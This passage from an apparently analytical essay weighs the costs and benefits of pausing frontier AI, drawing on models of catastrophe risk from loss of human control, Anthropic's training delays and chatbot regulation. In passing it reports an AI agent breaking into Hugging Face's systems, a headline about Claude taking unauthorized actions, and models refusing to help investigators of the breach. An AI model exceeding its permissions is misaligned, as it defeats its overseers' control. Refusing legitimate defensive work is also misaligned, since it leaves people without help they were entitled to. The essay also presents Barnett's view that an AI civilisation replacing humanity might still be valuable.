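*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) disputes the argument of *Astronomical Waste*. Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he has a commercial interest in faster AI. He agrees that an asteroid that wiped out all complex life could leave the universe without a great civilisation. But he argues that an AI that killed humanity would survive and could build a civilisation of its own. In his view, the victims would be the eight billion people alive at the time, which would be a terrible disaster but one to weigh against the billions of living people whom AI could help.

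He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing in those ten years. About 0.8% of people die each year, so if AI would save all of them, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.8 points to break even. If AI would save half of them, the delay has to cut it by about 0.4 points.

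Barnett's argument depends on an AI civilisation being nearly as valuable as a human one. He answers the objection that AI systems might have no feelings by saying there is no reason to think only biological brains can have them. He may be right, but anyone who is unsure should still worry. If there is an even chance that an AI civilisation would be worthless, human extinction loses half the value of the future on average. In the billion-year example, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk would then be worth a delay of 5 million years instead of 10 million.

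His better argument is that delay may not reduce the risk. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and he expects the same of AI. He adds that anyone who favours delay for the sake of the distant future must show that its effects would last, a standard nobody applies to housing policy because nobody could meet it. The comparison with aeroplanes works for failures that leave people alive to correct them. It also doesn't justify developing AI faster than now, since people find it harder to learn from a technology that changes quickly.

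### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies

Governments can act without first settling what future generations are worth. Shulman and Thornley count only the deaths of people living in the United States, at the usual official values. Drawing on published estimates, they put an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade at about 1%. They propose precautions, including research on AI safety, that would cost $400 billion. If these lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth at least $646 billion on cautious assumptions.

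The same method applies to a delay. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would save about 1.8 million American lives, worth $12.7 trillion at the lowest official value of a life, before any discounting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate from a survey that a year without any AI chatbots would cost Americans about $172 billion. So even a delay that took away every chatbot for a year would be worth the cost if it cut the risk by 0.014 percentage points, or about one chance in 7,000.

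A delay is much harder to justify if it also postpones an end to disease and ageing. Around 3 million Americans die each year. If a superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 1.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, more than 100 times the reduction needed otherwise.

Shulman and Thornley don't think governments should go as far as *Astronomical Waste* implies. Governments that treated future generations as overwhelmingly important could, for example, pay researchers large salaries not to develop technologies that carry even a tiny risk. People alive today would miss cures, and voters would not accept this. This also weakens Häggström's appeal to what people want, because most people probably care whether humanity survives, but not enough to give up everything else for it.

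### Stopping too much and stopping too little

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, argued that it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of doing too little. She compares people who fear that a halt would last for an extremely long time to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. She thinks such a long halt is unlikely, because people will not forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters believe.

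Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar reply to Bostrom some years earlier. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes him as saying that the risk of overshooting is real but far smaller than the risk of undershooting. The essay itself puts the chance that humanity never builds such an AI at more than 1%, but less than 10% barring technical obstacles or some other disaster.

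Bostrom is more worried about a halt that never ends. People may keep putting off the launch, and the officials in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. A strict worldwide ban would make this more likely, because no country could continue the work and show that it was safe. He also warns that a badly run pause could increase the danger, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries or into secret military projects.

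Whether Grace is right about the stakes depends on which people count. On the impersonal view, stopping for 30 years too long would do almost no harm compared with extinction. On the person-affecting view it could be a disaster, since nearly 2 billion people would die in that time at the present rate, and a superintelligence might have saved most of them. If a superintelligence could not have ended ageing and disease, far fewer of those deaths would be due to stopping, and her claim would be much easier to accept on either view.

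A permanent halt would be a serious loss even on the impersonal view, but a smaller one than extinction, because people would go on living and having children. Suppose a pause removed a 5% risk of extinction but had a 5% chance of becoming permanent. On that view, the pause would still be worthwhile unless a world without superintelligence was as bad as a world without people.

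## Can useful applications go ahead while riskier AI is delayed?

How much people would lose from a long halt depends on which AI systems it covers. If governments or companies could delay only the most dangerous systems, pupils and patients would keep their AI tutors and medical assistants.

### What people could gain from today's models

The tutors and medical assistants in the trials ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A pause in training would not take those tools away. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that after Anthropic put off training its next model in November 2026, its customers kept all the models they had, including two that were only three weeks old.

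Much of the benefit those models could bring depends on people using them. Many children in the Stanford trials never opened their AI reading platform, and many Ethiopian health centres have no digital tools.

Suppose an AI tutor adds 0.2 standard deviations (SD) to the scores of pupils who use it, but only 30% do. The average gain across all pupils is 0.06 SD. A stronger model with a 25% larger effect would raise this to 0.075 SD, while getting 60% of pupils to use the old model would raise it to 0.12 SD. In schools where use is this low, a year of providing tablets, electricity and teacher training would probably do more good than a year of progress in frontier AI.

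### Why the two are hard to separate

The same improvement can make a model both more useful and more dangerous. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding flaws in software. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model. *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that it also reasoned and wrote code much better than earlier models. Better reasoning might also help a medical assistant.

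A company can try to separate useful applications from riskier ones with filters. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, it sent high-risk requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model, Opus 4.8 (TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*). The company admitted that its filters would sometimes block harmless requests, and most questions about biology and chemistry went to the older model at first, according to the technology site VKTR. This hardly matters to a pupil who asks how plants make sugar, which the older model can explain well, but it matters more in cancer research, the example Pierson gave.

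Applications and frontier models also compete for the same staff. During an earlier safety effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). In November it reassigned more than 100 others, some of whom had worked on running models for customers. Making frontier models safer can therefore slow useful products even if no rule requires a delay.

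Training new models and running existing ones compete for computer chips, so a pause in training would free some chips to run existing models, which could make them cheaper or easier to get. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports, for example, that subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge for only two weeks after its release. Anthropic then planned to charge them for it separately until it had enough capacity.

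The most serious objection is that a pause could reduce investment in the data centres that also run tutors and medical assistants. AI companies pay for these data centres partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors, who might stop investing if they no longer expected returns from future models.

A short delay does not seem to put investors off. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after it joined the stock market, having raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But investors who accept a six-week delay chosen by the company may still be alarmed by a three-year delay imposed by law. Revenue from applications is also a problem for people who want a pause, because every subscription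 to an AI tutor may help pay for the next frontier model. If applications go ahead, slowing frontier development would require a separate measure, such as a limit on training.

### A laboratory with three uses for its chips

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months. The laboratory gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research, and the total doubles every six months.

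In this model, the chance of catastrophe at any moment, which Gan calls the hazard, is

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e<sup>−S</sup>

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Safety research adds to S, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger from every later model.

A regulator wants to promise that the chance of catastrophe will stay below about 5% a month for three leading companies together. It also wants to promise that no advance will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay could let a foreign rival overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to run, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. This would take 17 months if the laboratory did only safety research and that research was as productive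 as Gan assumes. The one-year limit on delay leaves 30 months for all the work. If the research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

One policy that keeps both devotes all the laboratory's computing power to safety research for the first year. By the end of that year the laboratory has four times as much power, so it can follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its power instead of half and put the rest into safety research. This policy works even if the research is only 69% as productive as assumed. The risk of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in Gan's main scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

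If the research is as productive as assumed, another policy also keeps the risk at 8%, and customers lose less, 4.1% of the five-year value. Under this policy, the laboratory spends seven and a half months only on safety research, then gives customers 39% of its computing power while it develops stronger models.

The policies are harsher than these percentages suggest. The 13% policy stops useful applications for 30 months, leaving customers with nothing, so that safety researchers can use the chips. The overall loss looks small because computing power grows so fast in the model that the first two years make up only about 7% of the five-year total. But better services in the fifth year can't help someone who dies of tuberculosis in the first.

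Gan also considers a pause closer to what people usually mean by the word. The laboratory stops capability research for a year and moves the computing power from that work to safety research, while customers keep their 45% share. The laboratory then follows its original schedule a year late, and customers get the computing power it no longer needs for research. The risk falls to 15%. By Gan's formula for the value of services, customers would lose about 3.6% over five years, mainly because better models reach them later.

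| Policy in Gan's scenario | What customers get during the delay | Value lost over 2 years | Value lost over 5 years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | No delay | None | None | 75% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare power to safety | Nothing for 30 months | 100% | 13% | 8% if research is 69% as productive as assumed, 2% if it is as productive as assumed |
| Seven and a half months of safety research, then a mixture | Nothing for seven and a half months, then 39% of computing power | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
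| A year's pause in capability research only | 45% of computing power, then 82.5% | About 36% | About 3.6% | 15% |

The last policy would keep the tutors running and remove most of the risk, but it would exceed the monthly ceiling near the end. Staying below the ceiling would require a pause of about 17 months, which would miss the deadline.

All these numbers are estimates. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for. Gan notes that other forecasters put the risk of an AI takeover at 25% by 2100, and that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. The case for a pause depends heavily on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, slowing capability research to use up the extra year would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points,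 because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

The scenario also favours pausing early. Pausing shortly before launch, as Bostrom recommends, is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier lessons go out of date.

The figures for lost services probably overstate what customers would lose if AI development slowed, because they don't include the chance that a catastrophe would end the services. If a catastrophe would end them, customers could expect to lose most of the five-year value under full-speed development, far more than under any of the slower policies.

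### Who can find a substitute?

Withholding a model delays some people more than others, because some can get a similar one elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares keeping a model under its maker's control with publishing its weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run it. In the paper's scenario, skilled attackers want the model for cyberattacks, and many scattered defenders want it to protect software. If the maker keeps control, each group looks for a substitute, such as a rival's model or a stolen copy.

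Suppose attackers find substitutes for the withheld weights at a rate of λ<sub>S</sub> a year and defenders at λ<sub>D</sub>. Withholding the weights gives attackers more time with the technology than defenders, on average, exactly when λ<sub>S</sub> is greater than λ<sub>D</sub>. Commey illustrates this with rates of 0.95 and 0.70, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so publishing the weights then would give new access to a larger share of defenders than of attackers.

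That is not enough to show that the company should publish. Unskilled criminals may have no substitute, so publication could help them more than anyone. A model may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, and publishing it adds more to attackers' abilities than to defenders'. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, and defenders gain nothing until they have used the model to repair their software. With the illustrative figures, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and publish later.

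Filters can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff asked commercial models to help investigate, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own computers.

Commey's reasoning is about defenders, but it partly applies to pupils and patients too. A rich hospital that cannot get one company's model can usually buy another's, while a rural health post may have to wait until somebody brings it a cheap tool. Publishing a model's weights would not necessarily help the health post. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, but its maker recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Most people use AI that runs on a company's computers, so a company can keep its weights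 secret and still offer the man with the cough a chatbot.

### What Anthropic's delays withheld

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including Apple, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. The public got Fable 5 nine weeks later, though Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had earlier thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model. Until then, ordinary users kept the models they already had but went without one that was better at reasoning and coding. That probably made almost no difference to a pupil learning fractions, but a programmer or a scientist may have lost more.

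The effect of the nine weeks is harder to judge. With Commey's illustrative figures, a chosen defender would have about a one-in-three chance of putting protection in place before attackers found a substitute or the public got the model. A longer head start would raise that chance, but never above 72%, because attackers might still find a substitute first. These odds probably understate the value of Anthropic's approach, since it released Fable 5 with filters and did not release the weights.

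In November 2026 Anthropic announced two separate delays. It put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

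The training delay had no immediate effect on users. It might make a future model late, but smaller-scale research continued and the company expected to make up some of the lost time. The release pause affected users immediately because it held back models that Anthropic could otherwise have offered. Anthropic did not name those models or say how long the pause would last, so outsiders cannot estimate the loss.

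Lifland calculates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. If that is right, the delay will probably postpone useful capabilities by very little too. Someone who thinks it is too short to improve safety can't consistently call it a disaster for patients. Its main benefit may be the work reassigned staff do on security and alignment, which the calculation leaves out.

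A different rule comes closer to delaying only the dangerous part of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes pausing development, partly because of AI's benefits, but proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its future frontier models. The rule would not by itself stop the company from offering that model to schools and clinics during the wait.

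Lifland estimates that such a rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These medians are very uncertain and assume that the rule covers every improvement to a model. Pupils and patients would still wait longer for future models, but they would not have to wait for the one that already existed. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the rule.

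### Prescriptions in Utah

Some governments regulate particular uses of AI instead of frontier models. In January 2026 Utah began a trial that lets an AI made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions, but not opioid painkillers or drugs for attention disorders. The AI asks the patient about side effects and other medicines, then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

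A trial like this needs no new frontier model, and it could help people who would otherwise run out of tablets. Before the trial began, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. But deciding how to treat a new illness is a different task from renewing a prescription, and agreement with a doctor does not show that patients are healthier. The checks are also likely to miss rare faults. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of finding no such mistakes in 250 renewals. To measure the benefit, Utah would need to know how many more people kept taking their medicine.

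### Chatbots that regulators leave alone

US federal rules for medical software depend largely on what a company says its product is for. Software that advises a doctor can be exempt from FDA review if the doctor can check its reasoning, but software sold to patients for diagnosis or treatment does not get that exemption. A general chatbot usually falls outside the rules because its maker does not present it as a medical device.

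Safer applications can end up reaching people later than riskier ones. By November 2025, when FDA advisers met to discuss chatbots for mental health, the agency had not authorised any device that used generative AI to treat mental illness, but people in distress could already talk to ChatGPT.

State bans on AI therapy have a similar weakness. After Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI in August 2025, the maker of Ash, a chatbot designed for therapy, blocked it there, but general chatbots remained available. The law sets fines of up to $10,000 for each violation and still lets therapists use AI for tasks such as paperwork. Nevada had passed a similar law earlier that summer.

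There is some evidence that a specialised chatbot can help. Researchers at Dartmouth College gave one called Therabot to about half of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and put the others on a waiting list. After eight weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, more than in the waiting group. Staff watched the conversations and could step in. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and it is easier to do better than a waiting list than to do better than another treatment.

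Illinois had good reason to be cautious, since a company that calls its chatbot a therapist may persuade vulnerable people to trust it too much. But banning specialised tools while leaving general chatbots available could push people towards something worse. An exception for supervised trials would let researchers test whether the specialised tools are safer.

### Late arrivals in Europe

Companies have also launched several AI products later in the European Union than elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but to people in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its first American launch. Apple's AI features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, roughly five months later than in the United States, and the company blamed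 European competition law for the delay.

Europeans probably lost little from these delays, because nearly all of them could use ChatGPT in the meantime. While they waited for Bard, they missed only what it did better than the next best chatbot. In return, Google gave users more information about their data and more control over it before the European launch. None of the delays was meant to prevent a catastrophe, and they did not slow frontier AI, since the companies kept training their models in the United States.
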